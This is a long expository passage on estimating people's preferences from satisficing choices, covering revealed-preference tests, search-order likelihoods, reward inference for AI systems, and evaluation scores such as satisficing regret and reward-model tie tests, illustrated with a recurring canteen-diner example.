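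When someone chooses an option from S, at least |S| − k(S) of the others must be worse, where |S| is the number of options in S. One choice doesn't show which ones are worse, but combining choices can. Suppose that k is 2, so at most one option can be better than the chosen one. A tenant chooses flat 1 from flats 1, 2, 3 and 5, then flat 2 from flats 1, 2, 3 and 4. If flat 3 were better than flat 1, no other flat in the first set could be, so flat 1 would be better than flat 2. Flats 1 and 3 would then both be better than flat 2, which contradicts the second choice. Flat 1 must therefore be better than flat 3, and the same argument shows that flat 2 is also better than flat 3.

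To test a whole record, the analyst builds a ranking from the bottom up, starting with the options the person never chose. The analyst then repeatedly adds any option that already has enough others below it in every set from which the person chose it. The record fits if every option can be ranked this way. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) extend the test to games between several people and show how to find the smallest k that fits.

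The canteen diner chose three different meals from the same four, so the smallest k that fits is 3. If k is 3, D must be the worst meal. This matches the conclusion from full support without assuming anything about the search order. If k is 4, however, the analyst learns nothing. Choosing the smallest k that fits amounts to assuming that the person is as close to a maximizer as the record allows.

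Barberà and colleagues point out that satisficing with this kind of threshold requires people to know roughly what is available before they find it. A car buyer may know which models exist without knowing which dealer has them. Such knowledge is less plausible for someone looking for a flat in an unfamiliar city.

### Choices from lists and sequences

Telling a satisficer from a maximizer is much easier if the analyst knows the search order. A maximizer without ties chooses the same option however the list is arranged, while a satisficer with two acceptable options takes whichever comes first. Showing the list forwards and then backwards can therefore reveal the difference.

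The satisficer in Rubinstein and Salant's paper on lists takes the last option if none is satisfactory. This person's choices reveal only which options are satisfactory. If the analyst can't see the order of the options and records only which ones the person sometimes chooses from each set, the choices look like those of a maximizer who likes some options equally. Even by changing the order, the analyst can't rule out a maximizer who likes two options equally and takes whichever comes first.

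Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study how people decide when to stop looking as options such as job offers or film recommendations keep arriving. Their satisficer has a ranking of the options, a threshold for what is acceptable and a limit on how many options to look at. The satisficer takes the first acceptable option, or the best one seen if none is acceptable within the limit.

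Suppose the ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the worst acceptable option is *b*, and the limit is two. If the sequence starts with *b* and then *a*, the satisficer takes *b*, but a maximizer with the same limit would take *a*. If it starts with *c* and *d*, both take *c*, even if *a* comes next.

The analyst can therefore look for options that the person takes as soon as they appear. A satisficer can have several such options, but a maximizer with limited attention has only one, the one they like best.

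Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that three conditions characterize their satisficer, all of which concern sequences where nothing acceptable turns up before the person stops:

- If the person chooses an option from a wide selection, they also choose it from a narrower selection that includes it.
- Choices between two options at a time don't form a cycle.
- Replacing one unacceptable option with another doesn't make the person search longer.

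They also prove that if there are finitely many different options and the person stops on every possible sequence, then the person always stops within some fixed number of steps. So in principle the analyst can test the conditions with a finite number of observations. But the person still takes the first acceptable option, so even these data don't show how the person ranks the acceptable ones.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

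All these results depend on assumptions about how people choose. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can replace such assumptions. Their paper is about AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They assume that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help. Even then, any reward function is possible, because the person might have a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

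A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward, take little code. Three absurd explanations of the canteen diner are then among the simplest:

- The diner values nothing and follows a fixed routine.
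- The diner is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, such as eating C whenever they reach its counter first.
- The diner wants the opposite of what they do and is perfectly irrational.

Any explanation that fits the diner's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. Each of these three adds only a few lines of code to a description of that behaviour, so no other explanation that fits can be much simpler.

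We can't even tell whether the diner likes or dislikes a good meal by preferring simpler explanations. If we take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before acting, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost as short.

Mindermann and Armstrong cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function would make its regret at least half the largest possible regret. If nothing rules out that reward function, the assistant can't guarantee a lower regret than that.

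The final step of their argument is a conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. They note that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person judges it differently on different occasions, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine those details.

Simplicity would be a poor guide to people's preferences even if the shortest description of their behaviour included their real preferences and biases, which it might well do because these produce the behaviour. The absurd explanations and the version with the signs reversed would still be only slightly longer than the sensible explanation.

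Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. But the assumptions must be the right ones, and Mindermann and Armstrong warn that the logit rule gives misleading results when someone repeats the same suboptimal choice, as the diner does with C.

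An analyst can infer a good deal from a satisficer's choices under modest assumptions. If the diner has fixed utilities without ties and satisfices with full support, the analyst can rule out all three absurd explanations and identify the acceptable meals. If the threshold also changes and the analyst knows the search order, they can rank some of the acceptable meals as well.

Extra data help only when combined with assumptions of this kind. Choice process data, for example, record more behaviour, but a perfectly irrational person could produce the same behaviour. They become evidence of preference once the analyst assumes people switch to options they like better. Shuffling the options can make full support more plausible, but other assumptions have to come from outside the data, as when Caplin and colleagues assumed that students prefer more money to less.

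## Estimating preferences with a model of how people search and compare

To estimate utilities from a satisficer's choices, an analyst needs a likelihood, a formula for the probability of each recorded choice given the utilities, the acceptance threshold and the search order. The analyst then looks for the utilities and threshold that make the recorded choices most probable. The simplest case is a person who reads a list from the top.

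### A menu read from the top

Suppose the canteen diner now orders from a printed menu that lists the meals as D, C, A, B. The utilities are still 3 for D, 7 for C, 10 for A and 8 for B, and the threshold is 6. Real people don't apply a threshold perfectly, so let the diner accept a meal of utility u with probability

σ(u − 6) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − 6))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of a second option. A meal exactly at the threshold has an even chance of being accepted.

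A diner who orders the meal in position *k* has accepted it and rejected every meal above it. For a threshold *t*, the likelihood is therefore

P(*k*) = σ(u_k − t) × Π (1 − σ(u_j − t)), with the product running over every meal *j* listed before *k*.

If the diner orders C, they have rejected D and accepted C, so the likelihood is (1 − σ(−3)) × σ(1) = 0.953 × 0.731, or about 0.70. The logit choice rule with the same utilities and β at 1 gives C a probability of about 0.04, because it predicts that the diner will usually order A.

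| Meal, in menu order | Utility | Chance of acceptance once examined | Chance that the diner examines it | Chance that the diner orders it | Chance under the logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 5% | 100% | 5% | 0.1% |
| C | 7 | 73% | 95% | 70% | 4% |
| A | 10 | 98% | 26% | 25% | 84% |
| B | 8 | 88% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 11% |

The formula for C contains no term for A or B, because the diner stopped before reaching them. If A's utility were 11 instead of 10, the likelihood would still be 0.70, but under the logit rule it would fall from 0.042 to 0.017. An analyst who uses the logit rule therefore treats the order for C mainly as evidence against A, even though the diner never looked at A.

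The two models are harder to tell apart than the gap between 0.70 and 0.04 makes them look, because both figures use the true utilities. An analyst who doesn't know the utilities can choose values that make the logit rule match the diner's orders exactly. Those values rank C first, then A, D and B, so the unacceptable D ranks above B. The mistake shows only if the menu changes. With the menu printed in reverse, the diner would order B on 88% of days and C on 0.2%, but the fitted logit rule would still predict C on 70%.

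### Estimating utilities from acceptances

When the analyst knows the order in which the diner examines meals, the best estimate of a meal's acceptance probability is the number of times the diner chose it divided by the number of times they examined it. The log odds of that share estimate how far the meal's utility is above or below the threshold. Only these distances affect the diner's choices, since raising the threshold and every utility by the same amount leaves the acceptance probabilities unchanged.

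It takes a long time to estimate how much the diner likes some meals. With the menu above, the diner reaches B on about one day in 217, so a year of lunches might include one or two useful observations of it. Shuffling the menu every day solves this problem.

This model can rank the acceptable meals, which is impossible when a satisficer has a fixed, exact threshold. The ranking depends on the assumption that the diner makes fewer mistakes about better meals, accepting A 98% of the time and C 73%. If the mistakes came from distraction and affected all acceptable meals equally, the diner would accept those meals at the same rate, and their estimated utilities would be equal. The formula may also need a threshold that falls during the search, since Reutskaja and colleagues found that people become more likely to stop as time passes.

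An analyst who doesn't know the order has to average the likelihood over all possible orders. If all 24 orders of the menu are equally likely, the probability of C is about 0.26. The choice then counts somewhat against A, because the diner may have seen A and rejected it.

There is a convenient shortcut for a website that shuffles its list on every visit and records which options each visitor opens. The analyst can use the ordinary logit rule but include only the opened options in the choice set. For the satisficer described here, this is exact except when a visitor opens everything and accepts nothing. The probability of opening a given group of options and stopping at option *k* is proportional to

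σ(u_k − t) × Π (1 − σ(u_j − t)) = exp(u_k − t) × Π (1 − σ(u_i − t)),

where *j* runs over the other opened options and *i* runs over all of them, including *k*. The last product is the same whichever option the visitor chose, so the choice probabilities within the group are proportional to exp(u), as in the logit rule. The shortcut depends on the shuffling. In a fixed list, the chosen option is always the lowest one that the visitor opened, and the analyst would mistake its position for quality.

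### Satisficing models fitted to real choices

Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, recorded both search and choice in a conjoint experiment, in which people choose among products that differ in several features. They modelled how people moved between products and within each one. In their model, a person takes the first product that is good enough on every feature, so a low price cannot make up for an unacceptable brand.

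The results supported this stopping rule, and the satisficing model predicted held-out choices better than a standard logit model did. People's opinions of the products they had seen also affected where they looked next. However, the satisficing model used search data that a standard logit model ignores, so its advantage may not come entirely from the stopping rule.

Most surveys record only the final choice. Sandorf and Campbell (2019), in *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments*, tried to detect satisficing in such data. They used a survey in the Republic of Ireland about what people would pay for extra services when buying chicken breast fillets, in which each respondent made a series of choices. They assumed that people considered the alternatives from left to right, took the first acceptable one and never went back. They didn't know what each person found acceptable,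 so they built 944 possible rules from the features of the products and estimated how likely each respondent was to be using each rule.

Maximizing was the dominant behaviour, and only a minority of respondents followed the same satisficing rule throughout. Still, allowing for satisficing improved the fit and significantly changed the estimates of what people would pay. Some improvement in fit is unsurprising with 944 rules to choose from. Stüttgen and colleagues used a harder test, which was to predict new choices. Sandorf and Campbell acknowledge that the left-to-right assumption is also strong, and they repeated the analysis from right to left as a check.

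They also let people change rules during the survey and found that the use of satisficing shifted between early and late choices. Accounting for this shift means splitting the series, which leaves fewer choices with which to detect a rule. Many choices are also uninformative because a satisficer and a maximizer would make the same one. If one of three products is the best, another is acceptable and the third is not, a satisficer picks the best product in three of the six possible orders, and a maximizer picks it in all six.

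Some researchers have asked people for their rule instead of guessing it. Sandorf and Campbell describe a study in which Grether and Wilde asked participants for their minimum requirements before the experiment. They also describe a model by Swait in which people can break their own requirements but lose some utility when they do. *The Stochastic Satisficing model* (2018) is another discrete choice model in which good features don't simply offset bad ones.

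Analysts who use existing survey data should check how the survey defines satisficing. Many survey researchers use the word for careless answering and test for it with trap questions, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. Someone who fails a trap question may not have an acceptance threshold.

### Models in which people overlook options

Another family of models keeps the assumption that people choose the best option but applies it only to the options they consider. In a well-known version by Manzini and Mariotti, a person notices each option *a* independently with probability γ(*a*) and takes the best one they notice. They choose *a* when they notice it and overlook everything better:

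P(*a*) = γ(*a*) × Π (1 − γ(*b*)), with the product running over every option *b* that is better than *a*.

This has the same form as the list-order likelihood, with "better than" in place of "listed before" and noticing in place of accepting. The diner's orders from the fixed menu could therefore come from someone who prefers D to C, C to A and A to B, and who notices D 5% of the time, C 73%, A 98% and B 88%. The two explanations imply almost opposite preferences, but their likelihoods are equal except on the rare days when the diner accepts nothing. Reversing the menu would distinguish them if what the second person notices doesn't depend on the layout.

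To estimate a model of this kind, the analyst needs either choices from many different sets or a change that affects what people notice but not what they like. Moving a product to a lower shelf might qualify. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), which reported the online experiment with 2,135 people described earlier, used choices from many different sets. The results favoured limited consideration over full attention and ruled out a logit rule with the same utilities and β at every level of difficulty. As with search order, the analyst must still assume something about attention, because otherwise overlooked options could explain any choice.

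### When other options change how good one looks

People who examine every option can still depart from the logit rule. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% choose Paris and 30% choose London. If adding a London trip without coffee raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%, the inferior option has made a similar one more popular. The logit rule can't produce this effect, because an extra option always takes some share from each of the others.

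De Peuter and colleagues build on a psychological model in which people see each option's utility with some error and compare the options feature by feature, with occasional errors. People then combine both kinds of information and choose the option with the highest expected utility. For example, London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and this comparison raises a person's estimate of London with coffee without changing their underlying preferences.

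The exact probabilities are too slow to calculate, so De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to approximate the person's estimates and another to approximate the resulting choices. They tested the method on four sets of human choices about hotels, rental properties, cars and the shapes of voting districts. The version that performed best on most of the data also lets the weight on each feature depend on the average features of the available options. Compared with the Bradley–Terry model and its multi-option form, this version reduced prediction error (the negative log-likelihood of choices not used for fitting) by 6% for hotels, 5% for districts, 4% for properties and 1% for cars.

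A much simpler model, a logit rule with the same adjustable weights but no psychological assumptions, achieved reductions of about 3% to 4% on the first three datasets. On cars, its 2% reduction was the largest of the models compared. This simpler model may be enough for an analyst who wants only better predictions.

The district data show why predictions are not enough for inferring preferences. People had compared pairs of districts by how compact they looked, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairs and checked whether its utilities put the districts in the same order as the separate rankings:

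| Model | Prediction error on pairs | Pairs of districts ordered as in the separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 58% |
| Logit with adjustable weights | 3,305 | 64% |
| Psychological model | 3,371 | 81% |
| Psychological model with adjustable weights | 3,276 | 76% |

The percentages are converted from the rank correlations that De Peuter and colleagues report. The plain psychological model predicted choices less well than the logit rule with adjustable weights, but its utilities agreed much better with the rankings. This evidence is promising but not conclusive, because there were only six sets of rankings and the result depended on prior assumptions about the psychological parameters.

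The method also needs many choice sets for training, all of the same size. More importantly for modeling satisficers, it assumes that a person compares all the options, so it would treat a product they never opened as one they had judged.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

An analyst who is unsure how someone chooses can estimate the person's preferences and method of choosing together. Suppose the analyst gives equal probability to two explanations of the diner's choices. In one, the diner is the satisficer described above. In the other, the diner follows the logit rule and has the same utilities, but with those of A and C swapped, which makes C the favourite.

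When the menu lists D, C, A, B and the diner orders C, the likelihoods are 0.70 for the satisficer and 0.84 for the logit chooser, so the probability of satisficing falls to 45%. The next day the canteen prints the menu in reverse and the diner orders B. The likelihoods are now 0.88 and 0.11, and the probability of satisficing rises to 86%. The first choice alone is weak evidence for the wrong preferences, but the second corrects this because the dishes are in a different order.

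*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied this approach to false beliefs and temptation. In its examples, a person walks through a small town to a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. The person values a reward that is *d* steps away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts rewards this way may set out for the café because they prefer it overall, then give in when they pass the doughnut shop. Someone who foresees this may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

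Evans and colleagues wrote each kind of decision maker as a short computer program. They calculated which combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error best explained the route a person took. In one case, the person ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. A model without temptation implied that the person preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed.

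The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. Their agreement with the model also doesn't show that either was right, since the walker was invented. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The stronger result is that people considered explanations similar to the model's. When 120 people who knew that the walker usually preferred the café rated explanations of a single walk, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Without that background, people more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences, as the model did.

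A satisficer could be another of these programs, but the analyst has to think of including it. If the person satisfices and every program on the list is a maximizer with some bias, the method will divide probability among the wrong explanations.

### Learning how behaviour relates to preferences

An analyst can try to learn biases from people whose preferences are already known, instead of listing possible biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Of the six kinds, one was optimal, two discounted the future inconsistently, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The study simulated each kind with and without random errors.

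The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the simulated people planned, using 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other examples. Acting on the inferred rewards earned on average 90% of the maximum, compared with 67% when the researchers used the same kind of network but assumed perfect planning, and 80% when they assumed the logit rule. A version without known rewards reached 86% by starting from an optimal planner and adjusting it. Without that starting point it reached 3%, in line with the earlier result that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences.

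Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the neural network's errors outweighed the benefits of learning. For an optimal planner, an exact mathematical model recovered 98% of the reward, against about 87% for the neural network. The exact model also did better for all five biased planners without random errors, even though it described them incorrectly. But it recovered only 9% when an otherwise optimal planner made random errors. A slightly wrong model can therefore beat a more flexible one, provided it allows for any random errors the planner makes.

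In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. The training examples pair behaviour with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' test, this method did at least as well as the earlier learning method for every kind of simulated person, and came close to the maximum. That suggests much of the earlier method's shortfall came from using a network to imitate planning.

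In a second test, a simulated robot arm reached towards the place where it should put an object, without picking anything up. The method used these gestures to infer rewards that let a new robot cover 82% of the distance to the goal on average. A robot trained on the true rewards covered 90%, and methods that imitate behaviour made no progress.

The method needed a lot of data for this. Its training set had 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. When demonstrations circled around the wrong place, cutting the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 0.93 to 0.50 on a simple reaching task, and from 0.78 to 0.02 on picking up and placing an object. A robot could also exploit errors in the inferred reward when the labels missed some situations.

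Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method estimates preferences as accurately as the behaviour allows. It still can't recover preferences that a satisficer's choices don't reveal. If people who rank A and B differently behave identically, the method will return their average utility for each meal. The proof also assumes that new people behave like those in the training data. A network trained on diners who read short menus might fail on diners with long ones, whose thresholds could be higher. No real people took part in these tests, so it is unclear where an analyst would find enough people with known utilities.

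### What a wrong model costs

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In one example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

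Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best route available to them, and robots that used the logit rule with the wrong set of routes. They measured how much reward each robot lost compared with one that knew the correct set. The cost depended on where the best route was:

| Relation between the robot's assumed set and the person's actual set | Best route overall | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
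| They overlap, and each has routes the other lacks | In both | −0.001 |
| The assumed set includes the whole actual set and more | Only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| They overlap, and each has routes the other lacks | Only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

Each average covers 24 simulated cases. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so most mistakes did no harm, but the loss in one case in the bottom row was almost 25. The worst inferences occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set, because the robot then infers the opposite of the person's preferences.

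Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes this less likely. The diner who stopped at C had considered only D and C. An analyst who assumes the diner considered all four meals makes the error in the middle row. One who assumes the diner considered only A, B and C makes the error in the bottom row, because C is the worst of those three. Including D helps, but the analyst still wrongly infers that the diner rejected A. Recording which meals the diner examined would prevent both errors.

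*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of a person's behaviour does not guarantee nearly correct estimates of their preferences. When actions can vary continuously, the person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the analyst's model and still lead to a very large error in the estimated rewards. The proof relies on the person's behaviour differing from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

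They also prove a more encouraging result. If one set of rewards fits best and the log-likelihood curves downwards enough as the rewards change, then

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × average model error.

Here *c* is the minimum curvature, and the model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Improving the model lowers the limit on the error in the rewards.

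The satisficing diner doesn't meet this condition. When the diner orders C, the log-likelihood doesn't depend on the utility of A, so *c* is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. Small improvements to an analyst's model therefore aren't guaranteed to improve the estimates for meals the diner rarely reaches.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who misjudged the physics of a task, cared too little about the future or were still learning. Smaller errors in the model of a person's behavior went with smaller errors in the inferred rewards. The same held for data from ten people landing a spacecraft in a video game, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. But the only unknown to estimate in that game was the position of the landing pad. Estimating separate utilities for many options, some of which people seldom examine, is harder.

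### Choosing a method for the data at hand

The choice of method depends mainly on what the analyst knows about search:

| Available data | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Final choices from one fixed layout | Logit rule, for prediction only | Mistaking position for preference |
| Final choices from lists in known, varying orders | List-order likelihood | People may not read from the top |
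| Shuffled lists, with a record of what people opened | Logit rule over the opened options | People may rule out options before opening them |
| Choices from many different sets, with search unobserved | Consideration-set model | Attention may depend on the other options |
| A few options side by side, with measured features | Logit rule with adjustable weights, or the psychological model | People may not have looked at everything |
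| Behaviour of similar people with known preferences | Supervised Reward Inference | New people may behave differently |

The choice of model also depends on its purpose. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers independently developed much the same logit formula for sequences of choices. They also describe a model of this kind with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. An analyst with a similar task has little reason to begin with a satisficing model.

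Modelling search is more worthwhile when someone will use the estimates in a new setting, such as a redesigned shop or an assistant that can examine every product. The analyst can test the candidate models by fitting them to choices from some layouts and checking which best predicts choices from another. In the canteen, one day with the menu reversed would be more useful for this test than another month with the same menu.

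Predicting well in a new layout still doesn't prove that the utilities are right, as the district data showed. An analyst can check the utilities more directly by placing an option that someone usually misses next to the one they usually choose, and making sure they examine both. If the diner then picks meal A over meal C, the logit estimate from the original menu was wrong.

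## Scoring behaviour when good enough is the goal

An analyst who has estimated someone's utilities can use them to score that person's choices, or those of a system that chooses for them. Under the usual metrics, any choice worse than the best option is at least a partial failure, which is a questionable standard for someone who only wants an option that is good enough.

### The usual scores

| Score | What it measures | What it assumes |
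|---|---|---|
| Average reward | The mean utility of the chosen options | Extra utility always matters, and a very good choice can make up for a bad one |
| Regret | The average shortfall from the best available option | The same, and the analyst knows the best option |
| Share of best choices | How often the chooser takes the best option | Second best is no better than worst |
| Match with the person's own action | How often a system does what the person did | The person's action was the only right one |

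Average reward and regret rank two choosers the same way if both face the same choice sets. They can disagree when the sets differ, because choosing a meal worth 7 causes no regret if nothing better is on offer. The losses that Caplin and colleagues calculated for their students were regrets of this kind. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015) point out in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* that only someone who already knows the best option can calculate regret.

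The share of best choices requires less information, but it depends on how the analyst treats ties. In a preliminary test for *ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's reactions to videos, AI models rated each candidate answer separately from 1 to 10, and two or more answers often tied for the top rating. GPT-5's accuracy on the 150 items was 20% with ties counted as mistakes, 38% with ties broken at random, and 42% with tied items left out. For a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 21%, 39% and 62%. The models' scores are nearly the same except when tied items are left out, which leaves only the 50 items where Qwen gave a single answer the top rating. The benchmark avoids ties by showing all the candidates together and requiring one choice.

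### When several actions are right

Matching requires a record of what someone did, but no utilities. Developers often use it to test AI agents that operate phone apps. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes how an evaluator follows a recorded example of the task and compares the agent's action at each step with the recorded one. If two buttons lead to the same screen, an agent that presses the one not used in the recording may get no credit.

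*GUI-Libra* (2026) analyses a step with three possible actions: the recorded one, another that works, and one that doesn't. Suppose one agent divides its choices evenly between the two working actions, and a second agent takes the recorded action 60% of the time and the failing one 40%. The first never fails, but it matches the record only 50% of the time, so the second scores higher. Training an agent to match the record can also make it less robust, according to *GUI-Libra*, because it explores fewer alternatives and becomes worse at recovering from mistakes.

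The canteen diner, who chooses C on 60% of days and A and B on 20% each, shows the same problem. Suppose a system can't predict which counter the diner will reach first. It matches the diner's choice on 60% of days if it always serves C, on 44% (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) if it picks meals at random with the diner's own frequencies, and on 20% if it always serves A, the diner's favourite. All three strategies provide an acceptable meal every day, and their scores differ because of the position of the counters.

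*LiteGUI* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the agent's action with every action on a list of valid ones and keeping the best match. With A, B and C on the list, all three canteen systems would score 100%. But somebody has to draw up the list, which in the canteen means finding out which meals the diner accepts. Matching the diner's actual choice is still a sensible goal for someone who only wants to predict it, such as a canteen manager deciding how much of each meal to cook.

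### Counting only the shortfall

The share of acceptable choices is the proportion of choices that meet the acceptance threshold. Satisficing regret also measures how far the others fall short. If the threshold is *t* and the chosen option has utility u, the satisficing regret of that choice is

max{*t* − u, 0}.

With the diner's threshold of 6, serving D costs 3 and serving any other meal costs nothing. The table compares the diner with three systems, averaging each score over many days:

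| Chooser | Average reward | Regret | Share of best choices | Share of acceptable choices | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diner | 7.8 | 2.2 | 20% | 100% | 0 |
| A on 80% of days, D on 20% | 8.6 | 1.4 | 80% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always C | 7 | 3 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The system that mixes A and D has less regret than the diner but more satisficing regret, because only ordinary regret lets excellent lunches on four days make up for a bad one on the fifth. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, deliberately prevent a surplus on one occasion from cancelling a shortfall on another. One of their examples is a cloud service that aims to answer at least 99% of requests within a time limit. Unusually fast service on Tuesday doesn't help customers who got slow service on Monday.

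The ranking also depends on the threshold. The diner has less satisficing regret than the mixed system at any threshold between 3 and about 8.7, and more at higher thresholds. At a threshold of 10, the utility of the best meal, satisficing regret equals ordinary regret.

The main objection to satisficing regret is that it gives the same score to a system that always serves A and one that always serves C. The diner values A more, but the score gives developers no reason to build the one that serves A.

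Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the diner has a threshold of 6. In the optimal search model from the first section, that threshold is right if examining each meal reduces the diner's utility by 0.8 units. If a system examines the meals instead, the diner avoids that reduction and the optimal threshold is 10. At that threshold, always serving C has a satisficing regret of 3. In that case, the objection is correct about the original score, because the score was calculated with a threshold that made sense only when the diner had to search.

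Alternatively, the diner may only want a lunch worth at least 6. The tie between A and C is then correct, but it is hard to see why A should have a utility of 10 and C only 7. An analyst who is unsure can rank systems by satisficing regret and break ties by average reward. This ranks always serving A first, followed by the diner's own choices, always serving C, and finally the mixed system.

Scores based on acceptability also require less information about preferences, which helps when the analyst has to infer them from a satisficer's choices. The analyst may learn from those choices that A, B and C are acceptable, but not how the diner ranks them. The analyst can then calculate the share of acceptable choices, but not regret.

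### Questions with several right answers

The same problem arises in tests of reward models, which score a language model's responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models. Most of its prompts came with one right response and three wrong ones, and a model passed if it gave the right one the highest score. The pass rate on these prompts is therefore a share of best choices, and random guessing would achieve 25%.

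The format doesn't work for a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Malik and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of 102 prompts, called Ties, and scored the models on two criteria. The first is that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second is that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 9, green 6, violet 3 and brown 2. It meets the first criterion because brown scores lowest, but fails the second because red and violet are 6 points apart, while violet and brown are only 1 point apart.

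The second criterion is stricter than satisficing regret. A language model that always answers "red" has no satisficing regret, since red is a correct answer. But a reward model that strongly prefers red would teach a language model to give only that answer. Malik and colleagues want the incentive for correct answers to outweigh any incentive for less varied ones.

Models that are good at finding a single right answer can differ widely on Ties. Two of the leading models in 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, both scored about 97% at picking the one response that stayed on topic, but they scored 67% and 91% respectively on Ties.

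How much this matters in practice is less clear. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from other tests, such as mathematics problems and trivia questions. A model's overall benchmark score predicted the quality of its picks well (a correlation of 0.87), but its Ties score was a weaker predictor. The researchers explain that none of those other tests directly measures the skill that Ties measures. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the skill is unimportant.

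Researchers may also leave such questions out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used the benchmark to study AI judges that pick the best of four responses. Ties didn't fit that format, so the study dropped it and used the other 1,763 prompts.

### Learning which options are good enough

Most mathematical work on satisficing regret concerns bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly from the same options and discovers how good each one is only by trying it. The rewards vary at random, so one try isn't enough to judge an option.

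A learner that tries to minimize ordinary regret keeps accumulating it. An option that did badly a few times may have been unlucky, so the learner has to keep retrying it, though less and less often. Reverdy and colleagues cite a classic proof that total regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices made.

They then define two features of a satisficing learner. Satisfaction means choosing an option whose average reward is at or above the threshold. Sufficiency means believing, with a probability above 1 − δ, that the option meets the threshold. The learner incurs regret only when it chooses an option below the threshold without being this confident that the option is satisfactory, so it incurs none when it is confident but wrong. They conclude that a learner can keep total regret below a fixed limit if it accepts some doubt, but not if it demands certainty (δ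 = 0).

*Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) showed that the second conclusion was wrong. The original proof relied on a result about learners who must find every option above the threshold, but a satisficer needs to find only one.

They use a measure that leaves out confidence and counts every shortfall. Their simplest algorithm tries each option once. After that, if any option's average reward so far meets the threshold, it chooses the one with the highest average. Otherwise it chooses at random. If the best option is better than the threshold, the expected total satisficing regret is at most

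Σ (gᵢ + 2/gᵢ + 2gᵢ/h²), with the sum running over every option *i* below the threshold.

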